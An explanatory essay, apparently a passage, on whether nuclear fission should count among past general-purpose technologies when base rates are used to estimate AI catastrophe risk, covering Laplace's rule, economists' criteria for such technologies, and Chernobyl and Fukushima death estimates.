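# Should nuclear fission count when past technologies are used to estimate the risk of catastrophe from AI?

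## How past technologies are used to estimate the risk from AI

One way to estimate the risk that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a global catastrophe is to count how often earlier technologies caused one. A global catastrophe is an event that kills at least 10% of humanity within a decade, which at today's population means more than 800 million people. Human extinction is a separate, more extreme outcome. Economists have listed the technologies that changed whole economies, such as electricity and the computer. The best-known list has 24 entries, none of which has caused a global catastrophe. The list omits nuclear fission, although fission gave a few governments the means to kill a large part of humanity.

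Counting past technologies appeals to people partly because personal estimates of the risk from AI vary so widely. Researchers use the half-joking term "p(doom)" for a person's own probability that AI will lead to human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists expert figures from 0% (Yann LeCun) through about 50% (Geoffrey Hinton) to almost 100% (Eliezer Yudkowsky), and attributes the guesswork to a lack of historical precedents. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is also no standard method for estimating p(doom). Language models agree with one another far more than the experts do. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models the same survey question and got a median of 10.0%, with the middle 90% of answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. But the models learned from overlapping human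 writing, so their agreement is weak evidence that 10% is right.

### Reference classes and base rates

AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gives the example of a car insurer, which sets a new customer's price by looking at past accidents among similar drivers. Those drivers are the reference class, the past cases grouped with the new one, and the share of them who had an accident is the base rate. If 6 in 100 drivers under 25 crashed last year, then 6% is a sensible first estimate for a 22-year-old, and the insurer can raise or lower it for mileage or a bad record. But suppose the same driver also lives in a village where 2 in 100 drivers crash, and drives a van for a living, and that 10 in 100 van drivers crash. The insurer can't choose among these groups by arithmetic alone.

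Forecasters still have good reason to start from past examples. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), the economist Zach Freitas-Groff collected reference classes for the danger from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. He supported the method with research on judgment. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued in 1993 that forecasts from past examples tend to be more realistic than forecasts from the details of the case at hand, and Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner observed that the best forecasters typically begin with a base rate and then adjust it.

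The class that comes to mind most easily for AI is general-purpose technologies, which are used across most of an economy, keep improving, and make many further inventions possible. Electricity, for example, lights homes, powers factory motors, and made refrigerators and radios possible. The zip fastener is not a general-purpose technology because, although it is used on coats, tents and suitcases, it did not lead to many further inventions.

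With these terms in hand, the argument from technology's record runs as follows.

1. AI is a general-purpose technology.
2. No earlier general-purpose technology caused a global catastrophe.
3. Before looking at the particulars of AI, a forecaster has no reason to treat it as more dangerous than the others.
4. The starting estimate for AI should therefore be low, and it should take strong evidence about AI itself to raise it.

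Most critics dispute the third step. Fission matters to the second step, because whether the record is clean depends on which technologies it includes and what counts as a clean outcome.

### The exchange between Cowen and Alexander

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) appealed to the history of invention. He wrote that nobody at the start of the printing press or the fossil fuel era had much idea of the changes to come. The press helped to bring about the scientific revolution and also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler, but Cowen argued that anyone replaying history would still take it "in a heartbeat". He concluded that "radical agnosticism" is the right response to predictions of doom. In his view, every specific scenario, including extinction, is unlikely, and societies should go ahead with AI while people work on making it safe.

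Cowen gave no base rate. The blogger Scott Alexander, a critic, suggested one while trying to work out what Cowen's argument could be. In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander accused Cowen of reasoning that because the future is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander then offered three guesses at a better version of the argument. The first was that things very rarely kill humanity, so the estimated risk should stay very low unless there is a strong argument to the contrary. Alexander suggested that one could support this by counting about a hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture, none of which wiped out humanity.

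Alexander replied that, about a dozen times, a species in the human line gave rise to a more intelligent one, which then wiped out its predecessor. By that count, the base rate for extinction is close to 100%. Alexander took neither figure as an answer. The example was meant to show that a base rate shouldn't count as evidence without an argument for its reference class. People on the forum LessWrong call this kind of back-and-forth "reference class tennis". Alexander's own estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction was 33%.

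The counterexample is weak as natural history. An ancestral species can disappear by gradually turning into its successor, and the statistician Jacob Steinhardt warns in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* that one might not want to call this a catastrophe. Freitas-Groff looked more widely at what happened to other species when a newly capable one arrived, and found that the share driven extinct ranged from 0 to 67%, with a weighted average of about 7%. That average is far below 100% but well above zero, so Alexander's main point still holds that the choice of reference class can change the estimate a great deal. Freitas-Groff thinks comparing reference classes is less futile than Alexander does, because some classes are more plausible than others, the spread of results is informative, and a reader can at least see which comparison a high or low estimate depends on.

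Cowen had answered Alexander by 30 March, when Further or Alternatively's *AI risks* (2023) rounded up the debate, and Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 270* records a further reply from Alexander. In April, on Marginal Revolution (2023), Cowen turned to the burden of proof. Cowen wrote that if the chance of disaster were 99%, or even 30%, somebody should be able to publish a refereed paper with a formal model of how it would happen, and Cowen could find none. Richard Ngo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, agreed that the field had published too few formal papers but doubted that a formal model would shed much light. Cowen's demand makes most sense to someone who already accepts a low starting estimate, because a reader who starts at 33% would want to see the model that brings the figure down.

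### The argument in 2025 and 2026

Later writers still appeal to history, but mostly without estimating a probability. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor view AI as a "normal" technology akin to electricity, according to a summary by the Berkman Klein Center (2025), a research centre at Harvard. In September 2025 they wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that they want people to treat AI like "other powerful general-purpose technologies". They argue that a technology's benefits and harms arrive when people deploy it, and that deployment is slow enough to give institutions time to respond. Yet the article with the car insurance example, in the same newsletter, denies that forecasters have any usable reference class for extinction by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore support comparing AI with past technologies but would reject a percentage based on that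 comparison. An essay titled *AI Is Not Normal Technology* disputes even the comparison, arguing that gradual effects do not show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies.

In *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026), Ben Landau-Taylor points out that since the First World War, people in the West have expected aerial bombing, nuclear war, overpopulation, pollution and global warming to end civilization, and it has survived. He treats AI as the latest of these predictions. He grants that each prediction deserves to be considered on its technical merits, and that technology becomes more destructive over time. The second concession weakens the argument, because a long run of harmless inventions is less reassuring about the newest one if inventions are getting more dangerous.

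The economists' list omits fission, but Landau-Taylor uses nuclear weapons as one of the main examples of a technology that people expected to end the world and that did not. Steinhardt takes a position between the two, writing that no technology has yet caused a catastrophe but that a large nuclear war could change that.

### How to get a number from zero events

Dividing catastrophes by technologies gives 0 in 24, or 0%. As a forecast this is too confident. A new driver who gets through 24 trips without a crash has learned that crashes are not an everyday matter, and has learned very little about whether they happen on one trip in 50 or one in 5,000. The same goes for technologies. If each one had some fixed chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, independently of the rest, the chance of a clean record across 24 of them would be (1 − *p*)^24:

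| True chance per technology | Chance that all 24 are harmless |
|---|---|
| 1% | 79% |
| 3% | 48% |
| 5% | 29% |
| 10% | 8% |
| 20% | 0.5% |

Even if 3% of such technologies are catastrophic, there is thus about a 50% chance of seeing no catastrophes in the record. Their absence is strong evidence against a rate of 20% but very weak evidence against a rate of 1%.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a way to turn such a record into a single estimate. Start by treating every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Then weight each value by how well it predicts the record, and take the average. For *n* trials with no events this comes to

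∫ *p*(1 − *p*)^*n* d*p* ÷ ∫ (1 − *p*)^*n* d*p* = 1/(*n* + 2),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. For *s* events in *n* trials, the general form is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), known as Laplace's rule. It has the same effect as adding two imaginary cases to the record, one with the event and one without. For 0 in 24 it gives 1/26, or 3.8%.

Treating every rate as equally likely is a strange assumption for catastrophes, since it gives rates above 50% as much weight as rates below. A common alternative is the Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), which gives more weight to rates near 0 and near 1. (A prior is the set of probabilities that a forecaster starts with before seeing the record.) Using the Jeffreys prior amounts to adding half an imaginary event and half a non-event to the record, so the estimate for *s* events in *n* cases becomes (*s* + 0.5)/(*n* + 1). For 0 in 24, that is 0.5/25, or 2.0%.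 Freitas-Groff used this prior for past inventions.

Both figures are chances per technology over the whole time people have used it so far, not annual risks. Because the record contains no events, the numerator (1 or 0.5) comes entirely from the starting assumption, which is why one method gives nearly double the other. The record affects only the denominator, so a longer list lowers the result even if the added entries could never have hurt anyone. Alexander's hundred inventions would give 1.0% by Laplace's rule and 0.5% with the Jeffreys prior. For Alexander's dozen extinct predecessors, the same two formulas give 93% and 96%.

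A risk of 2% or 3.8% is far below Alexander's 33%, which moreover refers to extinction, but it is still high. Few people would board an aircraft with a 2% chance of crashing. Even someone who fully accepts the argument from technology's record is left with a risk that would justify a good deal of precaution.

### What nuclear fission is

Nuclear fission is the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. When a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium-239 absorbs a neutron, it usually breaks into two lighter nuclei and releases energy and two or three neutrons, which can split more nuclei. In a reactor, operators keep this chain reaction steady, so that each fission causes one more on average, and the heat can drive a turbine. In a bomb, the number of fissions multiplies until the material blows itself apart, within about a millionth of a second. Fission was used in weapons before it supplied public electricity.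 Chemists in Berlin discovered it in December 1938, and physicists in Chicago ran the first reactor in 1942 as part of the American weapons programme. The United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with fission bombs in August 1945. The first fission power station to supply a public grid opened at Obninsk in the Soviet Union in 1954.

Because fission is used in both power plants and bombs, writers can classify it in different ways. The blog Further or Alternatively expresses doubt that AI will turn on people and predicts that it will add to life's risks and benefits much as cars, electricity and nuclear power plants have done. It does not mention the bomb. A chart from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), a magazine founded by scientists from the atomic bomb project, compares AI with nuclear weapons and leaves out power plants. It describes both AI and nuclear weapons as dual-use,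 with peaceful and violent applications, but only AI as general-purpose.

If the Bulletin's chart is right, the economists had a sound reason to leave fission out, and the count remains 24 technologies with no catastrophe. A forecaster therefore has to decide first whether fission belongs in the class, either as a general-purpose technology or because the class should include any technology of comparable power. If fission does belong, the forecaster must then decide what outcome to record for it. No nuclear war has killed 10% of humanity, so a strict count would add fission as a 25th case without a catastrophe, and the estimate for AI would fall slightly. But crises and false warnings during the Cold War several times brought nuclear weapons closer than usual to being launched, and the forecaster has to decide whether a technology with that history should count the same as the printing press.

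## The list of 24 technologies that leaves fission out

The list comes from *Economic Transformations* (2005), a book about economic growth by Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar. They set out to explain how living standards in the West rose to levels that no earlier society had known. They argued that a series of technological revolutions over the last 10,000 years drove this growth, and they listed the general-purpose technologies behind it. Richard Lipsey repeated the list, with dates, in a lecture to copyright economists in Berlin. The dates show when each technology came into common use in the West, which may be long after its invention (Lipsey 2007, *Technological Transformation, IPRs and Second Best Theory*).

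| Period | Technologies |
|---|---|
| Before 1000 BC | Domestication of plants, domestication of animals, smelting of ore, the wheel, writing, bronze, iron |
| Middle Ages to 16th century | Water wheel, three-masted sailing ship, printing |
| 18th and 19th centuries | Steam engine, factory system, railway, iron steamship, internal combustion engine, electricity |
| 20th century | Motor vehicle, airplane, mass production, computer, lean production, Internet, biotechnology |
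| 21st century | Nanotechnology |

The lecture's list has a 25th entry, the heavy plough of medieval Europe. Lipsey admitted that the plough lacks multiple uses and included it because it transformed farming when farming was perhaps 95% of the economy. Without the plough, the list has 24 technologies, the number people usually quote for the book.

Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of molecules, had almost no track record when Lipsey listed it. He dated it "sometime in the 21st century" and included it because its potential seemed so obvious. A forecaster who wants only technologies with a history would therefore start with 23. Lipsey added that he and his colleagues had come to consider the computer and the Internet one technology, which would leave 22. These changes make little difference, since Laplace's rule gives 4.2% for 0 catastrophes in 22 technologies and 3.8%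 for 0 in 24.

A more serious problem is that some entries are hardly separate trials. Railways and iron steamships ran on steam engines, and cars and airplanes on internal combustion engines. If a forecaster merges each of these groups into one entry, 18 technologies remain and the estimate is 5%. The list has 24 entries because of how finely the economists divided up history. That division was reasonable for their purposes, but there is no special reason to use it when calculating risk.

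### Six characteristics

In a later review, the same three economists spelled out what a technology needs in order to count. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy* (2018), gave six characteristics:

1. It develops together with the technologies that support it. Engineers use computers to design better chips, which then go into better computers.
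2. It makes many further inventions possible, including some that nobody could have built or afforded without it. Electricity helped to make the electronic computer possible, and the computer led to the Internet.
3. Some of those further inventions transform society, politics or the economy. Electric motors on individual machines helped Ford to develop the assembly line, which mass-produced the family car, which helped to create the suburb.
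4. It has no close substitutes. In most of its applications, nothing else would do the job, and the application would stop working without it.
5. It has a wide array of applications. It may have many uses, as electricity does, or a single use that most of the economy needs, as railways do.
6. It starts out crude, often with few uses, and grows more complex.

Bekar and colleagues deliberately left a surge in productivity out of the six, so that researchers could investigate whether general-purpose technologies speed up growth without assuming the answer. Their example is the laser, which they count as a general-purpose technology even though it fitted into the existing economy without much upheaval. Astronomers, shops and hospitals all use lasers, and many later developments depended on them.

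Yet the laser is not one of the 24. Lipsey described the list as "the main ones", so a technology can meet the definition without being on it. Fission's absence therefore doesn't settle whether it qualifies.

Hydrogen fuel cells, which make electricity by combining hydrogen with oxygen, are the opposite case. According to Bekar and colleagues, they have many of the features that could make a technology general-purpose, but they don't qualify because engineers have not made them efficient enough for most of the economy to adopt them.

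### How nuclear power and nuclear weapons score

Bekar and colleagues do not mention nuclear power or nuclear weapons, so the scores in this table are not theirs. The scores come from applying the six characteristics to each technology separately, and a reader who knows the nuclear industry well might change one or two of them.

| Characteristic | Nuclear power | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Develops with supporting technologies | Yes | Yes |
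| Makes many further inventions possible | A few | Hardly any |
| Those inventions transform society | No | No, though the weapons themselves changed politics |
| No close substitutes | No | Yes |
| Wide array of applications | No | No |
| Crude at first, then more complex | Yes | Yes |

Nuclear power most clearly fails the requirement that a general-purpose technology have no close substitutes. A reactor boils water to make steam, which drives a turbine connected to a generator. Burning coal or gas can do the same job, and falling water can drive a turbine directly, so users can get the same electricity without fission. Bekar and colleagues treat steam and hydroelectric generation as technologies that support electricity. By the same reasoning, nuclear power is another way to supply electricity, which is already on the list.

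They also suggest imagining that electricity disappeared and people had to switch to the next best thing. Semaphore and fast mail would be poor replacements for the telephone, and nothing could replace the Internet. The number of technologies lost gives a rough measure of how general electricity is. If nuclear power disappeared, the world would lose about a tenth of its electricity. There would be shortages, severe ones in France, until utilities built other power stations, but hardly any appliance or factory process would be gone for good. Crooked Timber's *Paper reactors and paper tigers* (2025) predicts that new reactors, if anyone builds them, will play a minor part in a system dominated by wind, solar and batteries. That is an opinion about the future, but these technologies already compete with nuclear power.

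Every industry uses electricity, which already has its own entry on the list. Someone could argue that fission should count too, because railways also have only one use, and every industry needs power just as every industry moves goods. But this argument would also admit coal-fired power stations and gas turbines as separate general-purpose technologies.

Reactors might have spread further if engineers could have made them small. A chain reaction needs a minimum quantity of fuel, and people nearby need heavy shielding from the radiation. In the 1950s, enthusiasts expected atomic cars and aircraft. The United States worked on a nuclear-powered bomber for about 15 years before President Kennedy cancelled it in 1961. Like the fuel cell, nuclear power has been used much less widely than people first expected.

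Nuclear weapons have fewer substitutes, because no other weapon can destroy a city in seconds, but they also have a narrower range of uses, namely destroying things and threatening to do so. American and Soviet engineers tried using nuclear explosives for civilian work, such as digging canals and releasing natural gas from rock, but both governments eventually gave up.

The score for transforming society is the hardest to settle. Nuclear weapons changed how the great powers deal with one another, and Lipsey takes military effects of this kind seriously. He had room in the lecture to describe only one example, bronze. In Mesopotamia, large forces with bronze spears and interlocking shields could surround a smaller force and destroy it with few losses. This made empires of several cities possible, and over a couple of centuries kings replaced priests as rulers. If bronze gets credit for such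 changes, nuclear weapons deserve some too. But the characteristic concerns the further technologies that an invention makes possible, and nuclear weapons changed politics without leading to many of those. Even with a generous score here, they would still fall short on breadth.

### Fission as a single group

Scoring power stations and bombs separately may understate the case for counting fission. The review's definition covers "a single technology, or closely related group of technologies", and biotechnology is on the list as such a group. Bekar and colleagues argue against researchers who would narrow biotechnology to one technique, the recombining of DNA. Someone who wants fission on the list could likewise argue for grouping everything that depends on splitting nuclei.

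Fission has more varied uses than most people would guess. Reactors produce molybdenum-99, which decays into a tracer that hospitals use in tens of millions of scans a year. They also produce cobalt-60, whose radiation sterilises syringes and surgical gloves, and the americium in many household smoke detectors. Naval reactors let submarines stay underwater for months and icebreakers work through an Arctic winter. Physicists use neutron beams from research reactors to find out how atoms are arranged in magnets and proteins.

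*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) uses a distinction from earlier work by Lipsey and colleagues that helps explain why this still falls short. A technology has a wide *variety* of uses if people do many different things with it, and a wide *range* of use if many industries and individuals use it. The screw has a wide range but little variety, because almost every industry uses it, always to fasten things together. Fission has a fair variety of uses, but most of them are in a few specialised places such as hospitals, navies and laboratories.

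Many of these uses also have substitutes. Particle accelerators can produce neutron beams and the hospital tracer, ethylene oxide gas can sterilise syringes, and smoke detectors can work with a beam of light. The submarine reactor is harder to replace, because no other engine can keep a large vessel submerged and moving fast for months.

Taken as a group, fission technologies come closer to qualifying than either power stations or bombs do alone, but they probably still fail. The definition doesn't allow a firmer answer, because Bekar and colleagues say that the difference between specific and general technologies is "a matter of degree" and that some technologies will always be almost, but not quite, general-purpose. At least one economist, Ruttan (2008), names nuclear power as a general-purpose technology, in *General Purpose Technology, Revolutionary Technology, and Technological Maturity*.

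### Objections to the category

If the boundary is this vague, the category may not be worth having. The economic historian Alexander Field objected that some single-purpose inventions, such as the cotton gin, had very large effects, and that some general-purpose ones, such as the felt-tipped pen, have little importance. Bekar and colleagues quote and answer both objections. Field also questioned whether steam, electricity and computing have similar enough histories to belong in one class.

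The pen is the easier case because it has many close substitutes and so fails the test. The three economists add that historians can rarely prove that a technology is *not* general-purpose, because further research may reveal missed uses. But for something like a pen or a screw, they can go through all the uses and find a substitute for each. In this respect, fission is more like the pen than like electricity, whose uses nobody could list.

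The cotton gin is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use the list to estimate risk. Bekar and colleagues reply that their theory allows other technologies to have some of the same effects, and they accept that some historically important innovations fall outside the class. That is a good answer for a theory of growth, which needs a coherent group, not a complete one. But a forecaster who treats the list as a full record of powerful technologies will miss some that changed history, and its makers never claimed it was complete.

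The economic historian Joel Mokyr (2006) questioned other choices in a review of the 2005 book. He asked why the list included ships and the wheel but not the screw, the ball-bearing or the pulley, and whether "factory production" is a technique at all. He noted that a general-purpose technology is one that works together with a lot of others, and that "how many is a lot the reader must decide." None of these complaints concerns danger; adding the ball-bearing and the pulley, for example, would give a forecaster two more harmless entries.

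Three economists at the University of Warwick attacked the requirement on which nuclear power does worst. Cave, Waterson and Battisti (2023), in *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure*, wrote that almost any technology most people would call general-purpose has substitutes, even if they are less effective. Everyone accepts electricity as an example, yet in the 1930s the gas and electricity industries fought hard over British households. Cave and colleagues therefore dropped the requirement and proposed five criteria of their own:

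- scope for improvement
- a wide variety of uses
- strong links with existing or potential technologies
- a tendency to prompt innovation in other fields
- a tendency to make other inputs, such as labour and machinery, more productive

The example of gas is weaker than it looks, because Bekar and colleagues require only that a technology be irreplaceable in many or most of its applications. A family could cook or heat water with either gas or electricity, but it could not run a vacuum cleaner on gas. Even if Cave and colleagues are right and the requirement about substitutes should be dropped, fission stays outside the class. Nuclear power would no longer fail for having substitutes, but it would still lack a wide variety of uses, and it would make workers and machines no more productive than the same amount of electricity from coal. Nuclear weapons would have a weaker case than before, because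 their lack of substitutes was one of the few points in their favor.

Including nanotechnology makes the list inconsistent. Lipsey included it for its promise but left out the fuel cell, which was also promising. An economist making a similar list in 1955 would very likely have included fission for the same reason. Mercatus Center's *General-Purpose Technologies Are Key To Unleashing Economic Growth* similarly names fusion energy, which comes from joining light nuclei, as a potential general-purpose technology, although a fusion plant would compete with the same coal, gas and solar power as a fission plant does. The consistent remedy is to remove nanotechnology until it has a record. The inconsistency doesn't justify adding fission, which has had 80 years to spread through the economy and has not done so.

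### Narrow use, large consequences

Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe reach a similar classification by studying war. They complain that writers on AI and military power tend to treat AI as a relatively narrow advance, like nuclear weapons or aircraft carriers, when electricity is the better comparison. In their account, electricity strengthened armed forces in many ways at once. Forts used searchlights against night attacks, commanders coordinated mass armies by telegraph, and warships fired their guns together from a single trigger. Electricity also made the factories that supplied the forces more productive. All this took decades, and countries with a strong civilian electrical industry gained the most.

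Ding and Dafoe write that fission had a "relatively bounded set of military applications", by which they mean nuclear weapons. This overlooks the reactors in submarines and aircraft carriers, though two applications are still few. They class nuclear power as dual-use but not general-purpose. Civilian demand drives the development of a general-purpose technology, whereas a country can keep a strong nuclear arsenal without a strong civilian nuclear industry.

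They call the boundary of the category "somewhat fuzzy", and their own choices show this. They exclude aircraft because aircraft engines have few uses, but the airplane is one of Lipsey's 24. Both sides still count electricity and the computer as general-purpose, and neither counts nuclear weapons.

In the same passage, Ding and Dafoe observe that although fission had few military applications, the effects of nuclear weapons on strategy developed in "multifaceted, unpredictable ways". A technology can thus have few uses and very large consequences. Someone estimating the chance of a global catastrophe needs to know how much damage a technology could do, and breadth of use is a poor guide to that. Lasers, for example, are used at the till in almost every shop, but they could do far less damage than nuclear weapons, which only nine countries have. Breadth of use is a natural measure for an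 economist studying growth or a strategist asking which country will gain from electrification.

There is little sign that the economists chose their criteria to keep a dangerous technology off the list. They were studying growth, and earlier versions of the criteria date from the 1990s, long before Cowen and Alexander argued about AI. The list includes bronze partly because of its effect on warfare, and Bekar and colleagues credit the three-masted ship with making European colonialism possible and describe its part in the Atlantic slave trade. The criteria exclude the atomic bomb, but they also exclude spectacles, the bicycle and the hot air balloon. Bekar and colleagues reject a rival category, Mokyr's "macro inventions", as too broad because it includes such things.

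The list may still favour safe technologies a little. To qualify, a technology has to spread through most of the economy, and governments try to stop the most dangerous ones from spreading. They guard enriched uranium and plutonium closely because both can be used in bombs, and these controls are one of the obstacles that have kept fission to a few specialised uses. Cost and shielding probably matter more, since they would make a reactor impractical in a car even if uranium were harmless to trade. But to the extent that governments keep dangerous technologies from spreading, a list of widely used technologies will contain fewer dangerous ones than a list of powerful technologies would.

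By the economists' criteria, a forecaster can leave fission out and say that none of the 23 general-purpose technologies with a record has caused a global catastrophe. This is reasonable evidence about what happens when a technology spreads through the economy, but much weaker evidence about technologies that can kill on a very large scale, because nobody selected the 23 for that capacity.

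## An economist's list that includes nuclear power

At least one economist's list of general-purpose technologies includes fission. In *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* (2006), Vernon Ruttan told the history of six that American military spending had helped to create: interchangeable parts and mass production, aircraft, nuclear energy and electric power, computers and semiconductors, the Internet, and the space industries. In a lecture that October, he dropped mass production and listed semiconductors separately, which kept the total at six. His 2008 paper names nuclear power again, in a footnote, along with the internal combustion engine, plant breeding and vaccines. Nintil's *Is war necessary for economic growth?*, a blog review of the book, quotes the economist Mariana Mazzucato, who cited all six to argue that governments were behind almost every general-purpose technology of the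 last century.

### Three tests

The 2008 paper sets out what a general-purpose technology should do. Ruttan took the tests from earlier work, chiefly by the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg:

1. Pervasiveness: it affects technical change and productivity across a large number of industries.
2. Improvement: it keeps getting better, which raises productivity and lowers costs in its own industry.
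3. Innovation spawning: it leads to new products and processes in the industries that use it.

These tests are easier to pass than the six characteristics of Bekar and colleagues because they don't ask whether a technology has close substitutes, the criterion that nuclear power most clearly failed. Ruttan did not score nuclear power on each test, but his history of the industry contains most of the evidence needed to do so.

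On pervasiveness, nuclear power has one large use, generating electricity, and it supplies a modest 19% of electricity in the United States, according to AIER (2026), a free-market think tank. Other industries benefit only through the electricity they buy. American utilities did little nuclear research because, Ruttan writes, they thought a reactor was "just another way to boil water".

The book lists "nuclear energy and electric power" as one entry. Electric power easily qualifies, since Ruttan credits the electric utilities with close to half of American productivity growth between the early 1920s and the late 1950s. But almost all of that growth came before there were any commercial reactors. If the two belong together, nuclear power is a later stage of electrification, as the jet engine was a later stage of aviation, and doesn't need its own entry.

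Nuclear power does worse on improvement. In the 1950s enthusiasts expected electricity "too cheap to meter", and by 1962 seven prototype plants were running in the United States. The Atomic Energy Commission, the government body that oversaw both reactors and bombs, knew that a reactor would cost more to build than a coal plant but expected cheap fuel to make up the difference. But the cost of comparable plants, adjusted for inflation, quadrupled in little more than a decade, and the average construction time rose to twelve years. Utilities cancelled the plants they had ordered after 1974, and when Ruttan's book came out they had ordered none since 1978.

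Costs rose in other countries too. Climate Etc.'s *Nuclear power learning rates* (2016), a pro-nuclear blog post, measures how the cost changed each time total capacity doubled. Until about 1970, each doubling cut the cost by 23% in the United States and by 27% to 35% in the other countries studied, except India. After that, each doubling raised the cost in every country studied except South Korea, with increases of 94% in the United States and 82% in Germany. The industry did get better at running its existing plants. American reactors produced about 40% more electricity in 2000 than in 1990 without any new construction. But Ruttan concluded in his lecture that no alternative source, including nuclear power, promised large enough savings to make electricity a leading source of growth again.

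Ruttan blames the rising costs partly on early design errors but mostly on stricter safety rules, which he doubts made reactors much safer. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) uses nuclear power as a case study of a valuable technology that some countries rejected, or regulated until it was too expensive to build. The improvement test doesn't account for why costs rose, but a forecaster should. If fear of accidents kept reactors expensive and rare, then nuclear power is missing from the economists' list partly because people thought it was dangerous.

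On innovation spawning, nuclear power led to submarines and hospital isotopes but little else. Engineers in the 1950s and 1960s hoped nuclear electricity would become cheap enough to split water for hydrogen fuel, but it never did. Bomb designers did help the early computer industry. The first program on ENIAC, the first all-purpose electronic digital computer, simulated the ignition of a hydrogen bomb, and the first commercial computer IBM installed outside the company went to the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in 1953. But innovation spawning covers inventions in the industries that *use* a technology, and the computer industry had bomb designers as customers without using fission itself.

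Nuclear power therefore fails two of Ruttan's three tests and does poorly on the third.

### The reviews of Ruttan's book

In *Review article* (2007), Jurgen Brauer, an economist who studies war and peace, made the same complaint about pervasiveness. He noted that reactors supplied 20% of American electricity in 2004 but only 8% of all the energy the country used. He could not see "in what sense nuclear energy is in fact a general-purpose technology". He also wondered why Ruttan had left out the standard shipping container, which revolutionised transport by land and sea.

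Brauer's larger objection was that Ruttan had shown that the military paid for these technologies, but not that nobody else would have. He pointed out, for instance, that a German civilian airline was flying passengers in Zeppelins before the First World War. He rejected Ruttan's boldest claim, that without military spending nuclear power "would not have been developed at all".

Ruttan has a good case. The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, cost about $2 billion against an early estimate of $100 million, and he finds it hard to believe that Congress would have paid for a project that size in peacetime. Government help continued after the war. AIER calls nuclear power a "government-enabled industry" and stresses the Price–Anderson Act of 1957, which capped companies' liability for accidents. But "at all" is probably too strong, even on the evidence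 in Ruttan's own chapter. He cites Chauncey Starr, a veteran of the nuclear industry, who guessed that in a peaceful world scientists would have developed reactors slowly and built small ones to make isotopes. A country short of coal and oil might well have then tried a nuclear power station, perhaps decades later.

In *Higgs on Government Programs and Economic Growth*, the economic historian Robert Higgs suspected that Ruttan picked the six technologies because he already knew that the government had played a large part in each. Higgs added that nuclear power and the space industries matter less to the economy than the other cases. His suspicion is a serious problem for anyone taking a base rate from the list. A list of technologies with military origins is likely to lean towards dangerous ones, whereas the list of 24 may lean slightly towards safe ones.

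Richard Lipsey, whose own list leaves fission out, reviewed the book for the *Journal of Economic Literature* in 2007. He wrote that readers owed Ruttan "a debt of gratitude" for showing once more how much public support had mattered to major technologies. According to Ruttan, Lipsey also observed that such support came mostly from defence in the United States and often from concern about economic growth in Europe. Neither remark helps to settle whether nuclear power qualifies. Lipsey, Bekar and Carlaw all commented on a draft of the 2008 paper, and nuclear power stayed in it, but the footnote acknowledging their comments does not show that they endorsed its inclusion.

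### The accident record of reactors

If a forecaster accepts Ruttan's entry anyway and takes it to mean only power stations, the worst outcomes on record are reactor accidents. The two most serious were at Chernobyl and Fukushima.

At Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, a reactor exploded in April 1986 and burned for days, spreading radioactive material across much of Europe. About 30 workers and firefighters died within four months. By 2005 doctors had diagnosed more than 6,000 thyroid cancers in people exposed as children or teenagers, 15 of them fatal. Estimates of the eventual toll are much higher and vary enormously:

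| People included | Estimated eventual deaths |
|---|---|
| The 600,000 most exposed | Up to 4,000 |
| Those, plus about 5 million others in contaminated areas | About 9,000 |
| Most of Europe, to 2065 | About 16,000 |
| The whole world | 30,000 to 60,000 |

The first two figures come from United Nations agencies, the third from a team at the International Agency for Research on Cancer, and the last from a report that a Green member of the European Parliament commissioned. In a book, three scientists from Russia and Belarus estimated nearly a million deaths. They attributed general increases in mortality after 1986 to radiation, a method most reviewers rejected.

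Researchers have to calculate most of these deaths, because nobody can tell which cancers the accident caused. Radiation experts usually assume that the risk of fatal cancer rises in proportion to the dose, by about 5 percentage points for each sievert (the unit of radiation dose), however small the dose is. Suppose 5 million people each receive 0.01 sieverts, roughly the dose from a CT scan of the abdomen. The expected number of deaths is 5,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 2,500. But about a million of those people would die of cancer anyway, and no health registry could detect another 2,500. The totals therefore depend on how many lightly exposed people the researchers include, and on whether very small doses do any harm.

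In March 2011, a tsunami cut off the cooling of three reactors at Fukushima, Japan. The Japanese government has attributed one death to the radiation, that of a worker with lung cancer. Stanford researchers John Ten Hoeve and Mark Jacobson estimated that the radiation would eventually cause about 130 cancer deaths, with a range of 15 to 1,100. The evacuation was more dangerous than the radiation. Local authorities attribute more than 2,300 deaths in the region to the upheaval after the disaster, many of them among old people who had to leave hospitals and care homes, though some of the dead had fled the earthquake and tsunami rather than the reactors.

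None of this comes near the threshold for a global catastrophe, 800 million deaths, which is 200,000 times the lowest Chernobyl estimate in the table and about 13,000 times the highest. If all of the world's roughly 440 power reactors had accidents that each killed 60,000 people, the total would be about 26 million. Even at the rejected figure of a million deaths per accident, it would be 440 million, spread over several decades. The lack of nuclear power may have done more harm than its use. Climate Etc. estimates that steady reactor construction after 1980 would have replaced enough coal to prevent 5 million deaths. The figure comes from an advocate, but coal smoke does kill far more people than reactors do.

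### Whether reactors and bombs are one technology

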